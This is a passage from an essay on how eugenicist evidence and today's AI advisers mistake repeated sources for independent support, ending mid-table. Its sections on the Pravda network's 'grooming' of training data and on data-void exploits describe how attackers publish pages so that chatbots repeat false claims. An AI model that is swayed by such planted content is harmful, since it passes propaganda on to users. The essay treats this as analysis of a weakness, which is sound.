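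The category was another problem. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan complained in 1932 that accurate work on heredity was impossible until researchers could diagnose the trait they were studying. Laughlin defined "feeble-mindedness" as an inability to cope without custodial care because of "deficient native mental equipment", which made the condition inborn by definition. A field worker who called someone "feeble-minded" was therefore making a claim about heredity, with or without evidence.

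Allen describes how little evidence Charles Davenport, the ERO's founder, needed to infer a gene from a family resemblance. Davenport noticed that naval careers ran in families and proposed that naval officers inherited thalassophilia, a love of the sea. He overlooked the possibility that sailors' sons went to sea because their fathers had. The Carnegie Institution later appointed a committee, which found that even records of hair form and eye colour were "relatively worthless" as genetic data if an untrained observer had made them. Field workers' opinions of a stranger's character can hardly have been more reliable.

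The ERO nevertheless presented its work as quantitative science. Haney (2024) argues in *Model Heredity* that enthusiasm for such methods was crucial to the campaign for compulsory sterilization, partly because the results looked more scientific than earlier medical anecdotes.

Intelligence tests seemed more objective than an observer's opinion because they produced a score, but many questions depended on the test-taker's culture. Allen notes that poorly trained staff often gave the tests, sometimes in pantomime to people who spoke no English. In one set of tests, the psychologist Henry Goddard classified 83% of Jewish immigrants, 80% of Hungarians, 79% of Italians and 87% of Russians as "feeble-minded". Laughlin put the rate for the whole American population at 0.5%. If both figures were right, "feeble-mindedness" was about 158 times as common among Goddard's Italians as among Americans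 in general. A fault in the tests is far more likely, and most of these results were later withdrawn.

During the First World War, the US Army tested large numbers of recruits with a written test called Alpha and another, Beta, for men who could not read English well. Lutz told the House committee that Italians made up a third of those who took Beta but only 14% of the immigrant population, so the sample was badly unbalanced. Laughlin still wanted similar tests for immigrants. He argued that the existing literacy test measured educational opportunity more than inborn ability, and that mental tests would measure inborn ability better. He was right about the literacy test, but he did not ask whether the mental tests had the same fault. Virginia later used test scores of this kind in its case for sterilizing Carrie Buck.

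The psychologist Carl Brigham also concluded from the same army scores that the popular belief in high Jewish intelligence tended to be disproved. By the Second World War, Jewish people were scoring above average, according to Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of 'Race Science'*, an opinion article by the scientist David Robert Grimes. Genes can't change that much in about 25 years, so the earlier scores must have reflected something else, such as schooling or knowledge of English.

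### National IQ figures in AI answers

In 2024, AI search products were giving average IQ scores for whole countries as plain answers. Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, came across them while investigating a company that promotes race science, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. When he typed "Pakistan IQ" into Google, AI Overviews, the summary above the search results, answered 80. It gave 75.2 for Kenya and 45.07 for Sierra Leone.

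Hermansson was trying to debunk the work of Richard Lynn, a University of Ulster professor who died in 2023, and recognised the numbers as Lynn's. According to Mind Matters, Lynn spent two decades as president of the Pioneer Fund, an American foundation that paid for research on race and heredity and had Laughlin as its first president.

WIRED's *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity Are Promoting Scientific Racism in Search Results* (2024) reported that other products also drew on Lynn. Microsoft's Copilot gave Sierra Leone an average IQ of 91 and linked to a website called Brainstats.com, which refers to Lynn's work. Two products whose sources led back to Lynn therefore gave answers 46 points apart for the same country. A user who saw only one answer would have had no reason to suspect that the figure varied so much between products.

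To measure a country's average IQ, researchers need to give a suitable test to a representative sample of its people. Lynn instead collected existing studies of whatever groups other researchers had tested. His figure for Angola came from 19 people, and his figure for Eritrea came from children in orphanages. People of Color in Tech (2024) calls his samples dubious and his methods questionable, and an expert told WIRED that the science behind the database was very poor.

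The figure of 45 for Sierra Leone should have raised suspicion by itself. Testers set the average of a reference population at 100 and scale the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall within 15 points of it. Only about one person in 8,000 in that population would score 45 or lower. An average of 45 would mean that half of Sierra Leoneans scored that low, which is hard to reconcile with a country whose people run farms, businesses and schools. The obvious explanation, as with Goddard's immigrants, is that the measurement was bad.

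A single figure for a country also hides changes over time. Scientific American reports that Kenya's national IQ rose by 26.3 points between 1984 and 1998, thanks to better nutrition, health and parental literacy. If scores can move that far in 14 years, an undated "Kenya IQ" means very little. But the study behind this claim tested rural schoolchildren, so the article, though critical of Lynn's work, makes a similar mistake when it attributes the result to the whole country.

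Companies have replaced the models behind these products several times since 2024, and only repeating the same queries would show whether current systems still give Lynn's numbers. More recent evidence concerns AI answers in general. *Google Search*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for children, found that Google's AI answers were not safe enough to be children's default source. It criticised Google for leaving children to evaluate the sources themselves. National IQ is a harder subject for a search product than the medical questions in the Princeton tests, because there are few good sources to find.

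### Why the method gets left behind

Google made a similar point in its defence, telling WIRED that the web contains little high-quality information for some very specific queries. This is plausible, and it suggests how a search system can end up returning a bad number. A page that lists a score for every country matches the query "Kenya IQ" almost perfectly. A critique of the list may discuss sampling without ever mentioning Kenya's score, so a search system is less likely to retrieve it. The best answer is that nobody has measured Kenya's average IQ well, but few people write a page saying so for each country.

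The question also encourages the adviser to answer with a number. An AI adviser that has found "75.2" can put it into a sentence or a table without understanding where it came from, but explaining the sample and the test takes another paragraph. If the user asked for something short, the adviser will probably cut that paragraph first. The number looks just as good without it, because a reader can't tell from "75.2" whether it came from a national survey or a study of one village.

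Politicians did this long before AI. In April 1924, Vaile told the House of Representatives that recent Polish immigrants in Buffalo, New York, outnumbered the native stock by 20,000. When a New York congressman objected, Vaile answered, "Then the gentleman does not agree with the census." Mezzano checked the census and found nothing to support the claim. In 1920 the city had 83,344 Polish speakers among 506,775 residents. Four years earlier Vaile had asked Laughlin the right question about percentages, so he understood how statistics could mislead, but he still used the authority of the census to defend his number.

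Laughlin's figures were easier to check than the answers from these search products. His method and figures were in the same printed hearing, so a congressman could have found the mistake by redoing the division. Someone who wanted to check Copilot's answer had to open Brainstats.com, trace the figure to Lynn and then find the studies Lynn had used. Microsoft told WIRED that Copilot provides linked citations so that users can explore further, but AI search encourages people to stop at the answer. WNYC's 2026 broadcast *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* describes how Google now wants to answer questions itself, so that users need not visit another website.

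AI advisers could also make numbers easier to check. A current model given Laughlin's testimony could redo the division in seconds and flag both the need for the ages of the Italian-born population and the fact that he used age to explain deformity but not insanity. It would need the full text of the hearing, and an official would have to ask it to check the number as well as supply it. No calculation could recover some of the missing information, such as what a neighbour really said to a field worker about someone's grandfather.

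## How one source comes to look like many

An official who doubts a number will often look for other sources. If four more reports give the same number, the official has good reason to trust it more, as long as each report has its own evidence. Source independence is the degree to which sources rest on separate evidence.

### What five reports are worth

Suppose a report is three times likelier to appear if a claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, each independent report then multiplies the odds on the claim by three:

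new odds = old odds × 3ⁿ, where n is the number of separate origins

Five independent reports multiply the odds by 243. If four of them are copies of the first, they would read the same whether or not the claim was true. The copies therefore add no evidence, and all five reports together multiply the odds by only 3. The table shows the effect on an official who starts with odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

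| Separate origins behind five reports | Odds multiplied by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 23% |
| 2 | 9 | 47% |
| 3 | 27 | 73% |
| 4 | 81 | 89% |
| 5 | 243 | 96% |

An official who mistakes one origin for five will feel almost certain of a claim that is probably false.

Repetition does add evidence if the person repeating the claim checks it first. Suppose an editor always repeats a true claim but catches a false one half the time. That editor's endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true, and four such editors checking independently would raise the odds from 3:1 to 48:1. The value of an endorsement therefore depends on how likely the endorser would have been to reject the claim if it were false.

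### One circle, many institutions

By the early 1920s, a congressman could have found support for eugenics in a breeders' association, a research office, two learned societies and an international congress. Mostly the same people ran them. Besides Davenport and Laughlin, they included Henry Fairfield Osborn, president of the American Museum of Natural History, and Madison Grant, a lawyer who wrote a bestselling book on the supposed superiority of northern Europeans.

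| Body | Started | Shared leaders and members |
|---|---|---|
| American Breeders' Association, eugenics committee | 1906 | Davenport |
| Eugenics Record Office | 1910 | Davenport, Laughlin |
| Eugenics Research Association | 1913 | Davenport, Laughlin |
| Galton Society | 1918 | Davenport, Osborn, Grant, Laughlin |
| Second International Congress of Eugenics, at Osborn's museum | 1921 | Osborn, Davenport, Laughlin |
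| American Eugenics Society | 1926 | Osborn, Grant, Laughlin |

The circle extended into Congress. According to *The Galton Society*, a history of the group, Albert Johnson joined the society soon after he became chairman of the House immigration committee. Johnson then appointed Laughlin as the committee's eugenics expert, and Laughlin practised his testimony at the society's monthly meetings. Grant helped Johnson draft the 1924 Immigration Act. The committee's chairman, its expert and several of the scientists who vouched for that expert all belonged to the society, which never had more than 32 members.

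At its peak, over half the club's members also belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and a third to the National Academy of Sciences. But Grant's biographer, Jonathan Spiro, suggests that some joined mainly for access to leading scientists. Such members would have given their endorsement whatever the evidence, so it added little more support than a copied report.

Members also influenced which research got done. Three of them directed a National Research Council committee on human migration that spent about $50,000 a year between 1922 and 1929 and produced about 50 publications. The publications were distinct, and some may have contained sound data. But the historian Elazar Barkan found that society members on such committees kept money from scientists whose research did not focus on race. The number of publications therefore partly reflected which research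 the committee chose to fund.

Two of the institutions have since described their part in the eugenics movement. Isaacs dates the Carnegie Institution's involvement to a 1902 grant to Davenport, and writes that its researchers helped lead the movement "with the expressed support of America's mainstream scientific community". In 2021, a century after the New York congress, the journal *Science* acknowledged that it and its publisher, the AAAS, had "played a shameful and notable role in the scientific acceptance of eugenics", according to BioEdge's *‘Science’ apologises for complicity in spreading the philosophy of eugenics* (2021).

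### The Jukes and the Kallikaks

Eugenicists in all these bodies also relied on the same few family studies. The oldest began in 1874, when Richard Dugdale inspected county jails for the Prison Association of New York and found six related prisoners in one jail. He traced their family through jail and poorhouse records and the memories of neighbours and employers. *The Jukes* (1877), named after his pseudonym for the family, estimated that they had cost the public about $1.3 million over 75 years. Dugdale thought heredity mattered, but he gave great weight to environment and believed better conditions could reform such families.

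Later writers kept discussing the family but mostly left out its environment. Arthur Estabrook, a researcher at the ERO, used Dugdale's original notes to find the descendants, and the Carnegie Institution published the result in 1916 as *The Jukes in 1915*. Because it covered the same family and started from Dugdale's notes, it was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. George William Hunter's *A Civic Biology*, a 1914 school textbook that Tennessee later adopted, had already used the family as a lesson in heredity and put its cost to New York at over a million and a quarter dollars. In 1924 Estabrook testified for Virginia at the trial that led to Buck v. Bell, which concerned the sterilization of a young woman. His credentials as an expert witness included the Jukes study, which had grown out of a jail inspector's notes from 50 years earlier.

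Hunter's textbook also used the Kallikaks, another pseudonymous family. The psychologist Henry Goddard, whose tests of immigrants produced such implausible results, published their story in 1912. His field worker, Elizabeth Kite, had traced the ancestors of a girl at a New Jersey institution back to a soldier in the Revolutionary War. The soldier supposedly founded two lines, one with a "feeble-minded" girl he met in a tavern and one with his respectable wife. Of 480 descendants in the first line, Goddard classed 143 as "feeble-minded", 46 as normal and the other 291 as unknown or doubtful. Hunter concluded that "the evidence and the moral speak for themselves", but gave pupils only the 143 and the 480, so they could not know that Goddard had reached no verdict on 61% of these descendants.

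Even the 143 cases were not 143 separate observations. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) describes a practice that critics found in American studies of this kind, including Goddard's. If two apparently normal parents had a "feeble-minded" child, the researchers assumed both carried the gene, then searched the family's history for ancestors they could also classify as "feeble-minded". One child's diagnosis could therefore lead to several more among dead relatives.

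### When a search returns one source five times

An AI adviser that retrieves five documents has to judge how many independent sources they come from. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested this with contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Four models answered from memory, then read up to ten web passages that opposed their answer. Passages from different documents changed 63–68% of the answers, while rewordings of a single document changed 70–77%, so the models gave repetition at least as much weight as separate support.

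Naphade had removed the sources' names and dates, which made the models' task harder, but including such labels does not solve the problem. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about invented people and places, each from a named source. The models generally preferred a government agency to a social media user. When the user's version appeared twice, all of them switched to it, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Naming two users above a single copy shifted them by only 6 points, so the repeated text mattered much more than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small model reduced the effect by up to 79%.

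Repetition does more harm when a claim is contested than when nobody disputes it. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked models about fictional events that only the supplied documents described. Extra copies and rewordings barely changed the models' accuracy, while documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post, raised it by 17–47%. For contested claims, Naphade found that models changed their answers less often, and rewordings affected them less, when they began with one document for the claim and one against.

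Some models can distinguish a repeat from new evidence when the text makes the origin clear. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave models two messages that came from either one original observation or two. Repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 percentage points, while replacing a shared origin with a separate one moved them by 58.7. The same replacement moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and the newer GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. But in another arrangement of the evidence, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. A model that does well in one test may therefore still fail to discount repeats in a real brief.

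Repeated evidence can also use up the steps a model has for searching. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five routes to one study with five routes to five studies. When GPT-5-mini saw all the evidence at once, repeats made it slightly less confident and separate studies made it more confident, as they should. In another test, models had to search for evidence themselves in a limited number of steps. Adding routes to one study led all four models to use more of their steps on evidence they had already seen. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 62 percentage points, although two of the other models became more accurate. An AI adviser may therefore reason well about repeats and still run out of steps before it finds the study that disagrees.

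### Models that make the same mistakes

A cautious official might ask several AI models the same question and trust the answer if they agree. This works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

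Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share errors. If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, and their errors are independent, they will both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time. When they agree, the odds that they are right are therefore 48 to 1. If they instead fail on exactly the same questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the odds drop to less than 7 to 1, not much better than the 4 to 1 for one model alone. Real pairs of models will usually be somewhere in between.

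Polling more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but an official couldn't have known which one.

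Shared training data is an obvious explanation, since developers collect much of their data from the same web, but neither study tested this directly. Kim and colleagues found that errors were more similar among models with the same developer, basic design or size, and also among more accurate models, even from different companies. In the Colombian test, models grouped by ability more than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Google's Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some wrong answers may be easy mistakes for any system that is fairly capable in a subject.

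Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave too much credit to less accurate models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The bias was stronger between models from the same company. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that the 12 models they tested accepted a wrong answer from an outside source more readily if they were already likely to give it. So if one model's mistake ends up on a web page, a second model with the same tendency may retrieve the page and treat it as confirmation.

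### Websites written for chatbots

Some people publish the same material repeatedly on purpose. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a description of a European language model, later investigators found that this "Pravda network" had published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. In an audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

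The investigators concluded that the network mainly aimed to fill the training data of language models, a tactic they called "grooming". Even if this tactic failed, a chatbot may repeat a propaganda site because its search finds little else on the question. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) calls such a question a data void, meaning that the amount of authoritative content on it falls below some threshold. For example, an obscure rumour about a Ukrainian official may appear on dozens of propaganda sites before any newspaper denies it.

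Chatbots would repeat the stories under either explanation, so the audit's figure cannot show which is right. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help. If the false stories persisted, the models had probably absorbed them in training, and if they disappeared, the search results were the more likely cause. The remedy depends on the cause. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their training data, but that would not stop a chatbot from finding the sites through a live search. If the problem is a data void, somebody has to publish a reliable page on the rumour, or the chatbot has to say that it found no good source.

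Both explanations can be true, since a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes how an attacker with no access to the model or the search engine can do this by publishing pages, for instance about breaking news or around an unusual phrase. But a void can also cause problems without an attacker. Richard Lynn began publishing national IQ figures long before chatbots existed, and search products still presented them as answers.

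### Papers by the hundred

Scientific journals offer better protection than the open web, but companies have found ways around it. The drug company Wyeth paid a communications firm to write dozens of articles that promoted unproven benefits of its hormone drugs and played down the harms, and leading doctors agreed to sign them. Comerford (2025) recounts in *We risk a deluge of AI-written ‘science’ pushing corporate interests* that the articles came to light when thousands of women with breast cancer sued. A doctor who read five of them would have seen five authorities agreeing, with no sign that one company was behind them all.

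AI makes such papers much easier to produce. Comerford points to studies that link a single factor, such as eating eggs, to a health outcome, such as dementia. Journals published about four of these a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in the first ten months of 2024. The rise doesn't show that companies were behind it, since many of the researchers may only have wanted more publications. But the method also suits anyone with a product to defend. If a researcher tests 100 factors that have no effect, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, about five will appear to matter by chance. The researcher can publish those five and leave out the other 95. If other people then search the same dataset, their papers share its sample and its measurement errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

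An AI adviser may not filter out bad papers. Pradhan and Goley (2026) found in *Trust, but Don't Verify* that six models could recognise fabricated statistics when examining them in isolation, but gave them the same weight as valid ones when combining several sources. An analytical style was enough for a source to influence the models, even when its confidence intervals were mathematically impossible.

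### Tracing a claim to its origin

Software could also expose false agreement at a scale people can't match. Greenberg had to work through hundreds of papers to trace the support for one medical claim to a single laboratory. Databases already record which papers cite which, so a program can follow those links much faster than a person can read the papers. Software could just as easily have compared the officers of the ERO, the Galton Society and the 1921 congress and shown a congressman the overlap before the vote.

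Once the program has found repeats, merging them works well. In Wang and colleagues' test, combining all routes to the same study almost removed the effect of repetition on the models' confidence, while the models still responded to separate studies. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found that the boundaries between documents matter even when the words are identical. Splitting one source's 160 words into four records increased its influence by 10–33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9–32 points, so a program that merges too much could make a well-supported claim look poorly supported.

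Deciding which papers to count as one source is the hard part. A paper may cite an earlier one because it depends on it, or only as a courtesy. In *HypER* (2025), models and experts agreed 63% of the time when they rated how strongly one paper built on another. The references must also be correct. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) found, in tests on rare diseases, that 88% of the author-and-year references from an unaided model pointed to the wrong paper. References tied to a paper's identification number took less than ten seconds to check.

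Some origins leave no trace in the text. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover shared origins from the words alone, because two sets of documents can have identical wording but different histories. A program that followed every citation in Wyeth's articles would have found the doctors who signed them, but it would have needed the company's records to identify who wrote them.

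## How scientific disagreement disappears from a summary

Besides merging copies of a claim, an adviser has to find the people who disputed it. American eugenics had many such critics. By 1927, when the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law, biologists had attacked the evidence that mental defects follow a simple rule of inheritance. One of them had also calculated how slowly sterilization would work even if the rule held.

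### What critics had published by 1927

An early attack on the ERO's work on mental defect came from a fellow eugenicist, David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London, who published a 62-page criticism in 1913. He thought Davenport's "fallacious methods of reasoning" were holding eugenics back, according to the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*. His laboratory favoured statistics over Mendel's rules, so an American reader could have attributed the attack to rivalry between two schools.

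G. N. Collins of the US Department of Agriculture wrote in the *Journal of Heredity* that a complete analysis of human traits was impossible at the time. But *A Warning to Eugenists* (1915), a notice of his article, shows that his doubts did not clearly help either side. Collins questioned whether the healthy child of a parent with a dominant defect was free of it, and a eugenicist could have taken that as a reason to restrict healthy relatives too.

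Thomas Hunt Morgan, the leading American experimental geneticist, went further in *Evolution and Genetics* (1925), calling it "extravagant" to claim a single Mendelian factor for "feeble-mindedness". Nobody had established where the condition began and ended, how many physical defects could produce it, or how often syphilis was the cause. He also doubted the family studies, because the families had lived in conditions that might "swamp a family of average persons". Parents could have passed on their troubles through example and poverty as well as heredity.

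Morgan was open to some eugenic ideas. He thought many differences between people were probably genetic, but insisted that there was no real scientific evidence of the kind available for animals and plants. He was also willing to suppose that eliminating a few extreme disorders might improve the human average. Someone summarising the chapter in one line could accurately quote him as either a critic or a supporter.

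### Punnett's 8,000 years

In 1917 Reginald Punnett, professor of genetics at Cambridge, asked how fast a recessive trait would disappear if nobody who had it had children. He took advice from the mathematician G. H. Hardy. The calculation needs only one quantity, *q*, the share of copies of the gene that are defective. If people choose partners at random, a child gets a defective copy from both parents with probability *q* × *q*, so *q*² of the population has the trait.

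Healthy people make up the remaining 1 − *q*², and they become the only parents. Affected people hold a fraction *q* of the defective copies, and healthy carriers hold the rest, which is *q*(1 − *q*) of all copies in the population. The share of defective copies in the next generation is therefore:

*q*₁ = *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*²) = *q* ÷ (1 + *q*)

Turning the fraction upside down gives 1/*q*₁ = 1/*q* + 1. Each generation of sterilization adds exactly 1 to the reciprocal of *q*, so after *n* generations:

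*q*ₙ = *q* ÷ (1 + *nq*)

If one person in 100 has the trait, *q* is 0.1 and its reciprocal is 10. If one in 1,000 has it, the reciprocal is about 31.6. Reducing the trait from the first frequency to the second takes about 22 generations. The next tenfold reduction takes 68 generations and the one after that 216, because healthy carriers hold a larger share of the defective copies as the trait becomes rarer.

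| People affected at the start | Fall after one generation | Fall after three generations | Generations needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17.4% | 40.8% | 22 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 10.1% | 26.2% | 39 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.0% | 16.6% | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 5.7% | 216 |

Punnett used an estimate that 3 in 1,000 people in the United States were "feeble-minded". He concluded that reducing this to 1 in 100,000 would take over 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. The formula gives about 298 generations.

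Opponents of sterilization quoted the result for years, but Punnett was not one of them. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the first International Eugenics Congress in 1912 he had presented "feeble-mindedness" as a promising target for elimination through segregation. In his 1917 article, he called a world without the "feeble-minded" a "most desirable goal" and proposed finding the healthy carriers and restricting their reproduction instead. At a prevalence of 3 per 1,000, about one person in ten would be a carrier, so the arithmetic that made sterilization look useless could also support a much larger programme.

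### Fisher's 17 per cent

In 1924 the statistician Ronald Fisher, an active member of Britain's Eugenics Society, answered Punnett in the society's journal. He first presented the same calculation as a percentage fall in each generation, where Punnett had counted the generations needed for each tenfold fall. If 1 in 100 people had the trait, sterilizing everyone affected would reduce it by 17.4% in one generation and by over 40% in three. The two men's figures don't conflict, but readers will think the policy hopeless if they see only "8,000 years" and may think it urgent if they see only "17% in one generation."

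The size of the first step depends heavily on the starting point. Fisher also tried Punnett's figure of 3 per 1,000 and reported a fall of over 11%, though the formula gives 10.1%. Even this lower figure was probably too high for a condition caused by one rare recessive gene.

Fisher then attacked two of Punnett's assumptions. He pointed out that no responsible authority thought all cases of "feeble-mindedness" were genetically alike, and that several genes were probably involved. He also argued that affected people often married each other. Two affected parents would have only affected children under the recessive model, so preventing these couples from having children would reduce the trait faster than Punnett had calculated.

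*The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) concludes that Punnett was wrong to treat the condition as a single recessive trait and that later research confirmed Fisher's view of its complex causes. Walter Bodmer was Fisher's student, and critics have called the article a defence of Fisher, but historians agree with it on this point. Punnett's formula is correct for a real recessive disease with random mating, and Fisher's point about marriage is mathematically correct. But neither calculation can predict the effect of sterilization in this case, because the label covered many different conditions, some of them not inherited.

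The dispute also rested on less independent evidence than it seemed to. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* traces Punnett's assumption to the Harvard geneticist Edward East, who had taken it from Henry Goddard, who wrote the Kallikak study. Fisher's argument about marriage relied on Goddard's data too. Later researchers found confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication in Goddard's work. An adviser that reported only the disagreement between Punnett and Fisher would have missed the weakest part of the case, because both men accepted it.

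Doctors who worked in institutions found a more direct problem with sterilization. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold estimated that only about 5% of people certified as mentally deficient had a parent who was also certified. Sterilizing certified people could therefore prevent at most about 5% of cases in a generation, and a voluntary scheme would prevent fewer.

Tredgold's estimate can also test Fisher's model. If 1% of people have a recessive trait, affected people hold 10% of the defective copies. The chance that neither of an affected child's two copies came from an affected parent is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so 19% of affected children should have at least one affected parent. Marriage between affected people would raise that share. Tredgold's figure is far lower, at 5%. It may be too low because many affected parents were never certified, or the model may be wrong. Affected people may also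 have had few children, in which case sterilization would have prevented fewer cases.

Lionel Penrose, a doctor and geneticist, surveyed patients at an institution in Colchester. His results, published in 1938, showed that mental deficiency had many causes, both genetic and environmental. Using statistical methods that Fisher had invented, he then argued that a slight improvement in the environment could easily outweigh any genetic effect of differences in family size.

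### How the assumptions fell away

*Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) draws on the Eugenics Society's letters to show how Fisher's 17% figure was briefly used as propaganda. The society distributed thousands of copies of his article during its campaign to legalise voluntary sterilization in Britain. Its president, Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for a longer version for doctors, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", and suggested that a formula or two would be useful. Mallet wanted the mathematics to impress doctors who opposed sterilization, and a formula they could easily check would have been less useful for that purpose.

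In July 1930 Fisher and other senior members wrote to *The Lancet* that preventing all "defectives" from having children would reduce mental defect by as much as 17% in one generation. They wrongly said this was true "even on the most unfavourable genetic and social assumptions". The 17% figure assumed a trait that affected 1 person in 100, and Fisher's own article gave about 11% for a trait that affected 3 in 1,000. The letter left out this assumption and presented a favourable case as the worst case.

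By October, Fisher had observed that most or all of the campaign committee would be afraid to mention the figure. The society's secretary, Carlos Blacker, complained that Fisher had apparently meant it only as an academic correction to how people used Punnett. The next edition of the campaign pamphlet left the figure out. Mallet told Fisher that an association of mental welfare workers, which had attacked the figure, might support the society's proposals without it. Parliament rejected the sterilization bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

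In this case the doctors' objections worked, because the doctors could compare the figure with their own patients. Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, had already pointed out that very few of its patients' parents were certifiable themselves. Members of Parliament also had other objections, including doubts that people judged mentally deficient could consent to an operation, so the discredited figure alone doesn't explain the vote.

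Even careful writers with no wish to promote eugenics still lose the context of these figures. Bodmer and colleagues found the historian Richard Evans wrongly giving 17% as Fisher's estimate of the share of the British population that was "defective". *Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics* (Morgan 2024), a history thesis by a medical geneticist, lists Punnett's 8,000 years among the critics' arguments and describes it as the time needed to eliminate the mutations. Punnett was calculating how long it would take for the proportion of people affected to fall from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and by his own formula about 6% of the defective gene copies would remain at the end.

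### Why geneticists kept quiet

Most geneticists who had doubts about eugenics did not publish them. William Bateson, who named the science of genetics, kept away from eugenic organisations mainly to protect his new field. He told Britain's Eugenics Education Society in 1921 that geneticists and eugenicists would work best "without organic connexion". But Aylward and colleagues show that he sympathised with the movement's aims, so his distance was not a veiled rejection of them.

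Thomas Hunt Morgan preferred to criticize in private. In 1915 he wrote to Davenport about the "reckless statements" being made on heredity, and promised to set a better standard in his own work. In 1920 he told Henry Fairfield Osborn, who was planning the New York eugenics congress, that most people at such meetings had little scientific training. Osborn assured him that cranks would be kept out, then forwarded the letters to Davenport, saying that Davenport would be amused.

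Meanwhile, Morgan's name was helping the other side. He had served on the ERO's board of scientific directors, and when its patron Mary Harriman handed the office to the Carnegie Institution, Davenport passed on her thanks to him. She felt that his name had lent the office's work "dignity and solidity" from the start. A congressman who looked up the ERO could have found Morgan listed on its board, but would not have found his letters to Davenport.

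The 2024 thesis suggests that geneticists may have had other motives for silence, seeing public argument as a lost cause, a distraction from research or a risk to their funding. The thesis warns historians not to treat silence as complicity. That is fair to the geneticists, but silence isn't evidence of dissent either, and an official in 1924 had no way to tell whether a geneticist's silence was complicity or dissent.

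Scientific societies were just as cautious. In September 1930 the potato geneticist Redcliffe Salaman wrote to *The Times* that British geneticists had kept their distance from the Eugenics Society, and that "retribution has overtaken us". Four years later a member of the Genetical Society, Britain's professional body for geneticists, wanted the society to answer Nazi claims about Jewish "blood". The society's president, J. B. S. Haldane, agreed with him privately but feared that a protest would split the membership. Members voted ten to five against letting their committee comment on heredity in the press.

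A literature search can misrepresent expert opinion when experts on one side publish their views less often. Suppose that 30 of 100 geneticists support a policy and 70 doubt its basis. If half the supporters publish their views but only one doubter in ten does, a search will find 15 supporters and seven critics. About 68% of the published opinions will favour the policy, even though 70% of the experts doubt its basis. An AI adviser could find and correctly count every relevant paper and still wrongly conclude that most of the geneticists support the policy.

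Some of the dissent reached ordinary readers. *Mental Deficiency*, a 1928 article in a New Zealand newspaper, cited Morgan and Punnett against the idea of a single factor for "feeble-mindedness". An official looking for the objections could have found them without access to anyone's letters.

### Was eugenics a scientific consensus?

The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that eugenics was not a scientific consensus, since geneticists and social scientists objected at the time. This matters to her because people often cite eugenics as proof that a scientific consensus can be disastrously wrong. A 2024 thesis reaches a similar conclusion from the letters of Charles Davenport and Thomas Hunt Morgan, arguing that the two men understood the science in much the same way and that Davenport put its limits aside when he campaigned for eugenics.

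According to Ludmerer, in *Genetics and American Society*, a rigid belief in heredity was the dominant view of human nature between 1905 and 1930, particularly among educated people. This view always had critics, but many prominent geneticists did not publicly denounce the eugenics movement until the late 1920s and 1930s. Punnett's *Mendelism* (1905), which has been called the first genetics textbook, ended by declaring that permanent progress was a matter of breeding rather than teaching. At Harvard, Castle published the textbook *Genetics and Eugenics* (1916), which had reached its fifth printing by 1921. Its title presented eugenics to students as a subject that belonged with genetics, though the title alone does not show that Castle supported sterilization. The journal *Science* has since acknowledged that it helped make eugenics respectable.

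Much of the disagreement comes from treating eugenics as a single claim. The case for sterilization depended on several claims, and scientists accepted some more than others.

| Claim | Support | Doubts in print by 1930 |
|---|---|---|
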